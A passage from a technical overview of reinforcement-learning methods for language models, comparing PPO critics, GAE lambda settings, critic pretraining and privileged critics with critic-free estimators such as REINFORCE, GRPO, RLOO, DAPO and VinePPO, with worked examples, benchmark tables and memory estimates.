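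At the first training step on the toy prompt, the policy still equals the base model, so all the KL terms are zero. A perfect critic gives values of 0.5 at the prompt, 0.29 after u and 1 after v.

| Sampled answer | First token, lambda = 0 | First token, lambda = 1 | Ending, any lambda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starts with u, reward 0) | −0.21 | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| B (starts with v, reward 1) | +0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
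| C (starts with u, reward 2) | −0.21 | +1.50 | +1.71 |

With lambda = 0, the tokens of C get the advantages worked out earlier, which lower the probability of u and raise that of the ending. With lambda = 1, the same sample raises the probability of u by a lot. The average advantage of u is still correct, since u gets −0.50 six times out of seven and +1.50 once, which averages −0.21. But the standard deviation is more than three times the size of that average, so it takes about 43 answers beginning with u before the average is two standard errors below zero. With lambda = 0 and a perfect critic, one such answer is enough to show that the advantage is negative.

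Now suppose the critic wrongly rates u at 1.20. With lambda = 0, u gets an advantage of +0.70 every time, and more samples can't correct it. In this two-token example, the average advantage of u is −0.21 + (1 − lambda) × 0.91, where 0.91 is the critic's error. That gives +0.24 at lambda = 0.5, −0.17 at 0.95 and the correct −0.21 at 1.

The same error changes the advantages of the endings that follow u, but it does less harm there. It shifts A's ending and C's ending by the same amount, and an equal shift to all possible next tokens doesn't change the average update, though it can add noise. So at lambda = 1, a wrong critic slows training but doesn't bias it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues write that a lambda below 1 introduces bias only when the value function is inaccurate.

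Even perfect credit assignment is correct only for the current policy. As C becomes more likely after u, u becomes the better opening, but the first updates make u less likely. The policy therefore has to keep sampling u often enough for C to become more likely after it, and the critic's value estimate for u has to be updated as that happens.

### Why critics are hard to train for language models

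A reward given only at the end of an answer provides very little signal for training the critic. A 5,000-token answer has 5,000 positions that need a value but only one score. The critic must predict the average score across possible continuations from each position, but the answer provides only one continuation, which may score above or below that average.

The usual way to initialize the critic makes this worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, and this became common practice. Both networks turn text into a number, but a reward model's scores for unfinished text can be unreliable, which is also a problem for reward-guided decoding. Huang and colleagues found that the reward model's outputs before the end marker were almost always negative, whichever policy had written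 the text. In one summary, the output was −4.87 after the first token and 0.65 at the end marker.

A critic with this bias gives rising value estimates over the course of almost any answer. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that advantages were therefore too high, and highest for the earliest tokens. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Soon after training began, the answers became much shorter and accuracy fell, although the reward did not depend on length.

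For example, suppose the critic predicts −4 for any unfinished answer. With a low lambda, a token that continues the answer leaves the prediction at −4 and gets an advantage of about 0. Stopping at once, even with a wrong answer, gets a reward of −1 and an advantage of +3, so the policy learns to stop.

The last difficulty is that GAE shrinks the change at the final token with distance, multiplying it by lambda for every token in between. At lambda = 0.95, a common default from robotics and video games, the weight is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, at a distance of 100 tokens, and practically zero at 1,000. The advantage estimates for early tokens then depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. If the critic's training targets use the same lambda, its early predictions are trained mostly on its later ones, and the real reward takes a long time to affect them.

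### Pretraining the critic and separating the lambdas

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, has two remedies. Before training the policy, they freeze it, sample answers from it and train the critic on the final rewards. They also use separate values of lambda for the critic and the policy. The critic always learns with lambda = 1, so its target at each position is the reward the answer received. The policy keeps a lower lambda to reduce noise.

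During pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the quick phase as learning the right range and the slow phase as learning which tokens help. Longer pretraining improved results up to a point. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that 150 steps led to overfitting.

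Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added a lambda that depends on the length of the answer. With l for the number of tokens,

lambda = 1 − 1/(α × l)

GAE has a lookahead of about 1/(1 − lambda) tokens before it relies on the critic. A fixed lambda of 0.95 gives a lookahead of 20 tokens for every answer, whereas the formula makes the lookahead a fixed fraction α of the answer's length. With α set to 0.05, lambda is 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.998 for a 10,000-token answer.

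Both teams removed parts of their methods to see what each part contributed. The table gives AIME accuracy in per cent. The columns are not directly comparable because the test sets and training settings differ.

| Version | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without critic pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-dependent lambda | not part of the method | 45 |
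| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

Critic pretraining matters most by far. Without it, VAPO collapsed in the same way as plain PPO. VAPO also makes four changes that don't concern the critic, such as a higher upper clipping limit, and removing any one of them lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. Yue and colleagues repeated the full method three times and got peak scores of 60 to 61, but don't report repeats for the reduced versions, so the smaller differences could be partly due to chance.

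In Yuan and colleagues' test, the best lambda for the policy was 0.99, which scored 41.9%, against 29.4% for lambda = 1. At 0.99, the final reward has almost no direct weight on tokens thousands of positions earlier. Information about it reaches the policy through the predictions of the critic, which has learned from the real rewards, so the policy depends heavily on the critic being right.

The next table shows how much weight the final change in expectations carries in the first token's advantage, for an answer of 8,000 tokens.

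| Setting | Lambda | Weight at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Common default | 0.95 | 10^−178 |
| Best value in VC-PPO | 0.99 | 10^−35 |
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.000000002 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.9997 | 0.08 |
| 40% weight at 8,192 tokens | 0.999888 | 0.41 |
| No reliance on later predictions | 1 | 1 |

Later work has moved towards the bottom of this table. Qi and colleagues compared a fixed lambda of 0.99, a lambda of 1 and the length-dependent formula with α = 0.4. The fixed 0.99 fitted the small training set fastest, but accuracy on unseen problems soon declined. A lambda of 1 avoided the decline but learned more slowly. Qi and colleagues judged the formula with α = 0.4 the best compromise. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, found that a lambda of 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than 1 on a set of reasoning puzzles. They point out that a search over values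 such as 0.9, 0.95 and 1 would miss the range just below 1.

Qi and colleagues made three further repairs, which they tested with lambda at 0.99 so that errors in the critic would show up in the policy:

- They limited the critic's output to the possible range of rewards. An ordinary output layer predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, even though the checker only ever gave 0 or 1, and these extreme values destabilised training.
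- They trained the critic on final rewards alone, as in VC-PPO, which made learning faster and more stable.
- They stopped normalising the advantages. Many implementations subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by the standard deviation. As the policy improves, the true advantages shrink towards zero, and the division turns what remains, mostly noise, back into full-sized updates.

In a larger experiment with about 40,000 problems, the output limit still helped. Removing normalisation helped only modestly, perhaps because the policy was still far from its best.

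### Larger critics and critics that reason

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that larger critics had errors similar to those of smaller ones. They froze an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. To estimate the true value of an unfinished solution, they had the model complete it several times and averaged the rewards. They trained critics of each size with ten random seeds, and results varied sharply between seeds.

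Shan and colleagues argue that the architecture is part of the problem. An ordinary critic must estimate the value in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and for some tasks the value function is believed to need more sequential steps than that, however wide the layers are. The lack of improvement with size is consistent with this argument, but the variation between seeds is less so. If the architecture alone set the limit, all seeds should perform similarly. Some did much better than others, which suggests that training also fails to find the best critic the architecture allows.

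Shan and colleagues instead use a critic that reasons in text and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It rates segments of the solution rather than single tokens. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a weak model may be unable to finish a solution that a strong one would complete. They trained the critic first on reasoning written by GPT-5 and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 − (actual reward − predicted value)². The reinforcement learning stage was essential, as GPT-5 itself had a mean squared error of 0.129 with the same prompt, compared with 0.051 for the fully trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

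The reasoning critics had lower errors than ordinary critics at every size, improved with size and varied less between seeds. They were also better at choosing between continuations, which matters more for training. Given eight possible next segments, the reasoning critic picked the best one 33% of the time and the ordinary critic 20%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

The gains for the policy were smaller. After training, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with the reasoning critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO, which has no critic. Most of the 1.5-point gain over VC-PPO came from two benchmarks, but the gap was still widening late in training, so a longer run might show a larger gain. Each training step with the reasoning critic took about 2.1 times the computation of standard PPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found that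 whether any critic is worth the resources it uses depends largely on the number of answers per update.

### Critics that see the solution

The critic is only needed during training, so it can use information that the policy doesn't get. A critic with this extra information is called privileged. For example, a critic that is given the solution to a Sudoku can check a half-filled grid against it, which takes much less work than judging the grid alone.

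According to Venkatraman and colleagues, when lambda = 1 the average update stays correct with the extra input if, given the text so far, that input is independent of the token the policy chooses next. A reference solution, other answers to the same prompt and the rewards for those answers all meet this condition. The rest of the current answer, its reward and any feedback on it do not, because they depend on the chosen token.

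Qi and colleagues point out that a fixed reference solution adds nothing to the ideal value function, because the prompt already determines that solution. The reference helps a real network because the network no longer has to solve the problem before it can evaluate an attempt.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested privileged critics with a 4-billion-parameter policy in four experiments, with two or three seeds each. In all four, training reward was higher than with an ordinary critic. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the policy filled one cell per turn and the critic was given the solved grid. In a test on predicting the behaviour of programs, the critic still helped when it was given only three other answers and their rewards, without a solution.

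In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the benefit depended on the amount of data. With 1,460 problems, giving the critic the reference answers made training faster, but accuracy on unseen problems peaked earlier and then fell. With about 40,000 problems, it improved both training and accuracy on unseen problems. When the reward came from a grading rubric, giving the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy. When solutions exist, a privileged critic takes little effort to try, but a held-out test is needed to decide when to stop training.

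### Signs of failure

The most useful measure of a critic is its explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − variance(reward − predicted value) / variance(reward)

An explained variance of 1 means the critic predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than a constant, and a negative value means it does worse. Yuan and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both advise pretraining the critic until its loss and explained variance are "sufficiently low", but "low" must be a slip for explained variance, since higher is better.

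Even a perfect critic can't reach an explained variance of 1, because the reward also depends on the part of the answer that hasn't been generated yet. On the toy prompt, a perfect critic explains none of the variance before the first token and 24% after it. It should explain more across many prompts, since some are easier than others. A critic whose explained variance stays near zero on a varied set of prompts hasn't learned which ones are hard. More pretraining, a higher lambda for the policy or privileged input may help.

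An explained variance near 1 can also mislead. Qi and colleagues saw it climb almost to 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. Their critic was learning from targets with lambda = 0.99, which contain its own earlier predictions, and it had become good at predicting those. Explained variance is informative only when it is calculated against the rewards that the answers actually received.

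For a critic that may be unreliable, Venkatraman and colleagues propose a safeguard called TETHER. It replaces the critic's prediction with

(1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers to the prompt + ρ × critic's prediction

The weight ρ starts at 0 and is then set to give the mixture that best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. This did better than the critic alone on all four tasks tested. On Sudoku it still did worse than a simple group average, even though ρ rose higher there than on any other task. A suspected reason is that a poor critic does most of its damage early on, before it has learned to predict well.

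A jump in the KL divergence from the base model is a warning that the policy may have degraded. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, the divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats. Their beta was 0.05, so the penalties were only about 2.5 and 4.3 points. The reward model's scores rose enough to offset them, so training succeeded by its own objective. But a GPT judge preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and in the samples that Huang and colleagues inspected, the policy had run its words together without spaces. Reading some answers before continuing the run can catch this kind of failure. A larger beta, a lower learning rate or fewer passes over each batch should slow the drift.

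When answers suddenly get shorter during training, the problem is often in the critic. In Yue and colleagues' plain PPO run, the model ended up answering directly without any reasoning. Plotting the average advantage against position in the answer helps to find the cause. If early tokens have much higher advantages than late ones, as in Yuan and colleagues' failed run, the critic was probably initialised from a reward model and not pretrained enough. If the plot is flat, the cause may instead be the per-token KL penalty or reward normalisation, which made summaries shorter in Huang and colleagues' tests.

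## Monte-Carlo estimation without a value network

Monte-Carlo methods drop PPO's critic and estimate the expected reward by averaging the rewards of complete sampled answers. The average requires no training and has no systematic error, but it is noisy and doesn't separate one token's contribution from another's.

### The REINFORCE gradient

To raise the expected reward, training needs its gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest. With ∇ for the gradient,

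∇ Σ policy(y) × r(y) = Σ r(y) × ∇policy(y) = Σ policy(y) × r(y) × ∇log policy(y)

where the last step uses the identity ∇log p = ∇p / p. The final sum is an average over the policy's own answers, so the software can estimate it by sampling some answers and averaging r(y) × ∇log policy(y). Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It never differentiates the reward, so any program can supply r. Because log policy(y) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, the estimator multiplies every token's gradient by the same reward.

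Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise. It leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged, because the amount it takes away is zero on average:

Σ policy(y) × b × ∇log policy(y) = b × Σ ∇policy(y) = b × ∇ Σ policy(y) = b × ∇1 = 0

The proof requires b to be the same whichever answer the policy writes, but b can differ between prompts.

The toy prompt shows how much a baseline can matter. With respect to the raw score that the model gives u as its first token, ∇log policy is 0.3 when the answer begins with u and −0.7 when it begins with v. The gradient estimate averages −0.15 with any baseline or none, so training makes u less likely. Its variance is 0.16 without a baseline and 0.05 with a baseline of 0.5, the expected reward. If the rewards were 5, 6 and 7, the variance without a baseline would be 7.1, and training would need about 150 times as many answers to get the same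 precision as with a baseline of 5.5.

### Where the baseline comes from

ReMax writes one extra answer to each prompt, always taking the most likely token, and uses that answer's reward as the baseline. RLOO and GRPO instead sample a group of G answers to the same prompt and compare them with each other. For answer i, the advantages are

ReMax: r(i) − reward of the most-likely-token answer

RLOO: r(i) − average reward of the other G − 1 answers

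GRPO: (r(i) − average reward of all G answers) / standard deviation of all G rewards

Dr. GRPO, a later variant, leaves out the division. Suppose the toy model writes A twice, B once and C once, so the group's rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.83.

| Answer | Reward | ReMax | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
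| A | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.90 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.51 |

Always taking the most likely token produces A, whose reward is 0, so the ReMax baseline is 0 here and doesn't reduce the noise. If the rewards were 5, 6 and 7 instead, the baseline would be 5 and would reduce the noise.

With four answers, the RLOO advantages are 4/3 of the Dr. GRPO ones. In general the ratio is G/(G − 1), because Dr. GRPO's average over the whole group includes the answer's own reward. Including it breaks the condition in the proof, but as Wei and colleagues point out, this only shrinks the average gradient without changing its direction. RLOO's baseline is also an estimate, and its noise raises the variance of the advantage by a fraction 1/(G − 1), which is a third with four answers and 7% with sixteen.

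Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. Under GRPO, u gets 1.51 from answer C, even though u lowered the expected reward. It also gets −0.90 from each of the two A answers, so its total is about −0.30 and the update makes u less likely, which is right for the current policy. If the model had written C twice and A once, the update would have made u more likely.

### Equal rewards and small differences

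If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a checker and a pass rate of p, this happens to a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a pass rate of 5% or 95%, that is 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of sixteen. At 50%, it is fewer than 1% of groups of eight. The share of groups with equal rewards is worth logging, since it tends to rise as the model masters its training prompts.

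Learned reward models rarely produce exact ties, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a related problem. Rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 produce the same GRPO advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 2, even if the small differences are only noise in the reward model. In simulated control tasks with continuous rewards, Wei and colleagues found groups whose standard deviations differed by a factor of several hundred. GRPO did worse with the division than without it in one of six such tasks. The danger is much smaller with a pass/fail checker and groups of up to sixteen, because the standard deviation of a mixed group then lies between 0.24 and 0.5. Dividing by it therefore changes the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of about two.

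The division also means that beta no longer has to match the reward scale, because doubling all the rewards leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. But the balance between reward and KL penalty now varies from prompt to prompt. Dividing a prompt's advantages by their standard deviation has the same effect on the direction of its update as multiplying beta by that standard deviation, so the penalty is relatively weak on prompts where all the answers score about the same.

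### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) gives GRPO's full objective, which keeps PPO's clipped ratio and puts the KL penalty directly into the objective instead of into each token's reward. The objective averages over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group. The first average divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.90 therefore gives each of its tokens a weight of −0.009 if it has 100 tokens, but −0.0009 if it has 1,000. Longer wrong answers thus receive a smaller penalty per token, which can teach the model to write at greater length when it is failing.

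Dr. GRPO removes this division by length as well as the division by the standard deviation. DAPO, which researchers led by ByteDance published in 2025, keeps the standard deviation but makes four other changes:

- It averages over all tokens at once, so that a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short answer.
- It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, the same remedy for falling entropy that helped RAFT++.
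- It discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts until the batch is full.
- It penalises answers gradually as they approach the length limit, instead of treating every truncated answer as a plain failure.

DAPO also omits the KL penalty. The third change keeps the number of useful groups constant, but it requires generating more answers to replace the discarded groups. If rewards are equal within 60% of groups, filling a batch takes 2.5 times as many answers. In their agent experiments, Wei and colleagues avoided this extra generation by leaving such groups out of the update without replacing them, which makes the effective batch smaller.

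### Credit for single steps without a critic

Training can work even when every token gets the same credit, largely because helpful tokens appear more often in the better answers and averaging therefore favours them. Asadulaev and colleagues propose a further mechanism. During gradient computation, information flows backwards through the attention connections, from later tokens to the model's internal state at earlier ones. They argue that this backward signal approximates the gradient of the value function, so a model trained without a critic still receives some information about value.

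The derivation is exact only for smoothed generation, in which tokens vary continuously, and the error bound for real tokens grows with the policy's entropy. Even with this mechanism, GRPO still multiplies the whole gradient of an answer by one number, so it rewards helpful and harmful steps in the same answer equally.

Extra sampling can give each step its own credit. Shan and colleagues judged their critics against the average reward of several continuations, and Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, build the same kind of estimate into PPO in place of the critic:

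1. Split each sampled answer into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of each step, sample K continuations from the current policy.
3. Use the average reward of the K continuations as the value at that point.
4. Give every token of a step the same advantage, the value after the step minus the value before it.
5. Update the policy on the original answers only, and discard the continuations.

The value after the last step is the answer's reward. On the toy prompt with K = 9 continuations, the estimate after u has a mean of 0.29, which is the correct value, and a standard error of 0.23. More continuations make the estimate more precise, but even K = 1 gives the right gradient on average. *VinePPO* uses K = 9 by default.

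For an answer of ten equal steps, sampling nine continuations from the start of each step generates about 50 full answers' worth of extra text, if each completed answer is as long as the original. This is partly offset because modern software generates many continuations in parallel and the method needs no critic. A training step still took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one.

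Even so, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy on competition mathematics in less total time. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time, and the smaller model needed 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time. The researchers tuned the settings for PPO and reused them for VinePPO, which makes the comparison fairer to PPO than most. VinePPO was also more accurate than RLOO and GRPO, but those runs used the same number of answers for updates as VinePPO, not the same total number of sampled answers.

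The same experiments give a good reason to distrust a critic even when its explained variance is high. PPO's critic had an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps and estimated their true values with 256 continuations each, the critic picked the best step hardly more often than chance for most of training. Both results are possible because a critic can explain most of the variance by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones, while the policy update depends on much smaller differences between steps within one problem.

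VinePPO is harder to recommend for today's long reasoning. If answers become ten times longer and steps stay the same length, there are ten times as many points to evaluate and each continuation is ten times longer, so the method generates a hundred times as much extra text. Longer steps reduce the extra text but make credit assignment coarser. The method also depends on resuming from exactly the same state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, warns that feeding text back in can put the model in a slightly different state from the one it stopped in. For an agent, the software would also have to restore files and running programs, which is often much harder than restoring text.

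### When a critic is worth having

Most comparisons between critics and group averages use a single batch size (the number of complete answers or agent runs in one policy update). Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

The comparison of GRPO with PPO covered three settings. The control tasks, a swinging pendulum and a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah, needed little enough compute to repeat many times with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 actions. For mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 10,000 problems of medium difficulty, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For agents, Qwen3.5-4B was trained to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, over as many as 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

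GRPO and PPO started from the same policy and used the same form of update, so they differed mainly in their advantage estimates. GRPO used up to sixteen answers per prompt, while PPO used one. With language models, PPO's critic was pretrained and was given reference solutions or grading tests. The PPO versions used VAPO's length-dependent lambda with different values of α. A smaller α made the advantage estimates depend more on the critic's later predictions. For the first token of a long answer, the final reward's direct weight is about 0.00005 at α = 0.1, 0.14 at α = 0.5 and 0.51 at α = 1.5.

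The table gives average test scores in per cent, over five benchmarks for mathematics and two for terminal agents.

| Setting | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
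| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 answers per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 or more answers, GRPO tied with the two PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic and beat the one that relied on it heavily. With terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

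Some of GRPO's deficit at the smallest batch sizes probably comes from its small groups. At a batch size of 4, each batch had two prompts with two answers each, and two answers to a problem with a 50% pass rate get equal rewards half the time.

Compute use follows the same pattern. With terminal agents, PPO at a batch size of 128 scored about the same as GRPO at 512, and Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO used 91 GPU-hours and GRPO used 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO agent runs shared. Including all of it brings the total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO versions with 18% to 29% less compute. A critic therefore reduces total compute when samples are scarce but increases it when they are plentiful.

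### Gradient direction and noise

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern through the direction of the gradient, since common optimisers largely ignore its size. Two numbers describe an estimator. Its alignment is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. Its noise scale is the variance of the gradient from a single answer divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The expected cosine between a batch's gradient and the true gradient is then approximately

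alignment / √(1 + noise scale / batch size)

A larger batch reduces the noise in the gradient estimate but not its bias. Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000, while PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 1,000. With 100 answers per update, the cosines are 0.16 for GRPO and 0.24 for PPO. With 10,000, they are 0.85 and 0.76. The cosines are equal at a batch size of about 4,300. If PPO relies less on the critic's later predictions, its alignment gets closer to 1, and this crossover moves to larger batches or disappears.

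Wei and colleagues tested this on the control tasks, which were small enough for them to compute a nearly exact gradient from about two million episodes per checkpoint. They compared both estimators with that gradient. The formula predicted the measured cosines in HalfCheetah with a median error of 0.003. From update 500 onwards, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint there, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

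Longer tasks make the gradient noisier because every action adds a random contribution, while the reward is still a single number. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the variance of the plain REINFORCE gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, provided the typical size of each action's contribution stays bounded. When the number of actions increased from 5 to 200, GRPO's measured noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in the pendulum task.

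The training results showed the same pattern. In the pendulum task, GRPO began to outperform PPO with α = 0.1 at a batch size of 4 when there were 5 actions, 256 when there were 25, and 65,536 when there were 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, both PPO versions that relied lightly on the critic still outperformed GRPO at the largest batch size tested, 65,536.

In the control tasks, PPO with a lambda of 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the critic's benefit there came from estimating the expected reward at each point, and little came from replacing the observed reward with predictions. In mathematics, giving the critic access to solutions changed PPO's results on held-out problems by less than a percentage point.

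The exact batch sizes at which GRPO catches up aren't a reliable guide for training large models, because the language models tested had only 3 and 4 billion parameters, with one starting model per setting. The agent results come from a single training seed, so their error bars cover only the evaluation, and a second run could change a gap of one or two points. The policy's learning rate was the same at every batch size, which may not suit the largest and smallest equally well. Wei and colleagues measured gradients only in the control tasks, and mathematics differs from terminal work in much more than length. The general pattern is better supported, because it appeared in all three settings and its proposed mechanism passed a direct test.

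### One answer per prompt

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable verdict on critics in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, as Wei and colleagues would expect at the batch size used. Their method, SAO, uses a critic and trains on one answer per prompt. They compared it with GRPO at 128 answers per update, which GRPO divides into 16 groups of 8. The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

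| Test | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The first four are mathematics tests on which the model could run Python, and the last consists of real software repairs. To protect against stale samples, the runs in both columns drop any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. Ordinary GRPO, without that protection, collapsed after about 160 steps and scored only 84.2 on AIME. But an ordinary PPO variant with a critic collapsed sooner, at about 90 steps, so the collapses don't favor training with or without a critic.

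SAO and the protected GRPO performed about equally for the first 400 steps and diverged only later. The scores are averages over repeated evaluations of the trained models, not over repeated training runs, so some of the gap of about four points could be due to chance.

Training on one answer per prompt doesn't strictly require a critic. Hou and colleagues also tried a running average of the last eight rewards for each prompt as the baseline, but it scored only 79.8 on AIME and 55.3 on BeyondAIME. An average of old rewards reflects an older policy, and in a simulated writing task where the preferred style changed during training, a running average over the last 128 rewards adapted clearly more slowly than the critic. Training on single answers matters for learning from live users, who usually see one answer to a question rather than eight.

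Group averages also cause practical problems when training agents. Training has to wait for the slowest run in each group, and a crashed test environment can leave a group incomplete. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai removed runs that failed because of the environment when training its February 2026 model. If more than half the group remained, Z.ai filled the gaps with copies of valid runs. Otherwise, it dropped the whole group.

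### What open-weight laboratories used in 2026

Group averages were still common in technical reports on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), though Z.ai changed course during the year.

For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged the experts into one model by on-policy distillation. In this method, the final model generates answers and learns from the probabilities that the experts assign to them.

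JetBrains also used a variant of GRPO for Mellum2. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an objective that weights every token equally, as in DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and has no KL penalty.

For agent tasks, *GLM-5* defines the advantage as the reward minus the group average, without dividing by the standard deviation. In the final training stage, on-policy distillation, Z.ai reduced the group to a single answer. Each token's advantage in this stage is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, so it varies by token and can be computed without a group or a critic.

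Z.ai switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2. The newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that the agent tasks had become so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which made group averages awkward to compute. Hou and colleagues, two of whom worked on SAO as interns at Z.ai, report that the company used SAO in the model's agent training. The switch to PPO fits the finding that critics help most when runs are long and expensive, but the stated reason was practical, and one company's switch doesn't show that the others chose badly.

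The estimator may also matter less than the choice of tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation with no new algorithms, and credits essentially all of the model's post-training gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked training tasks. But DeepSeek held the algorithm fixed, so its result can't show how much a better estimator would have added.

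## Compute, memory and parallel running

Training uses computation once, while Best-of-N sampling and reward-guided decoding use extra computation for every answer, so which approach uses less overall depends on how many answers users will need. Generating sixteen answers takes sixteen times the computation of generating one, but the wait can be almost as short if the hardware generates them all at once.

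### Memory

A model that only writes or scores text needs 2 bytes of memory per parameter at 16-bit precision, which is 16 GB for the models in the table, all of which have 8 billion parameters. For training, the table uses an assumed 16 bytes per trained parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps.

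| Method | Models in memory | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Policy 16 GB, reward model 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Reward-guided decoding | Policy 16 GB, scorer 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Iterative tuning | Trained policy 128 GB, reward model 16 GB | 144 GB |
| GRPO | Trained policy 128 GB, reward model 16 GB, reference 16 GB | 160 GB |
| PPO | As GRPO, plus trained critic 128 GB | 288 GB |

By this count, Best-of-N fits on one 80 GB GPU, while GRPO needs at least two and PPO four. The count leaves out activations (the intermediate results that training stores) and the cache that a model keeps for each unfinished answer. The cache grows with the number and length of the answers, so with a large N it can take up more memory than the models.

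With a checker and no KL penalty, GRPO needs 128 GB and PPO 256 GB. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source training framework that can move Adam's running averages to main memory, which here would free 64 GB of GPU memory per trained model. *SAPO* (2026) removes the separate critic by using one model for both the policy and the values.

After training, the finished policy runs alone in 16 GB. Best-of-N needs its reward model for as long as it is in use.

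### When training pays for itself

A model with P parameters takes about 2P arithmetic operations to read or write one token, a multiplication and an addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6P, because the backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. These estimates exclude the extra computation for attention in long texts.

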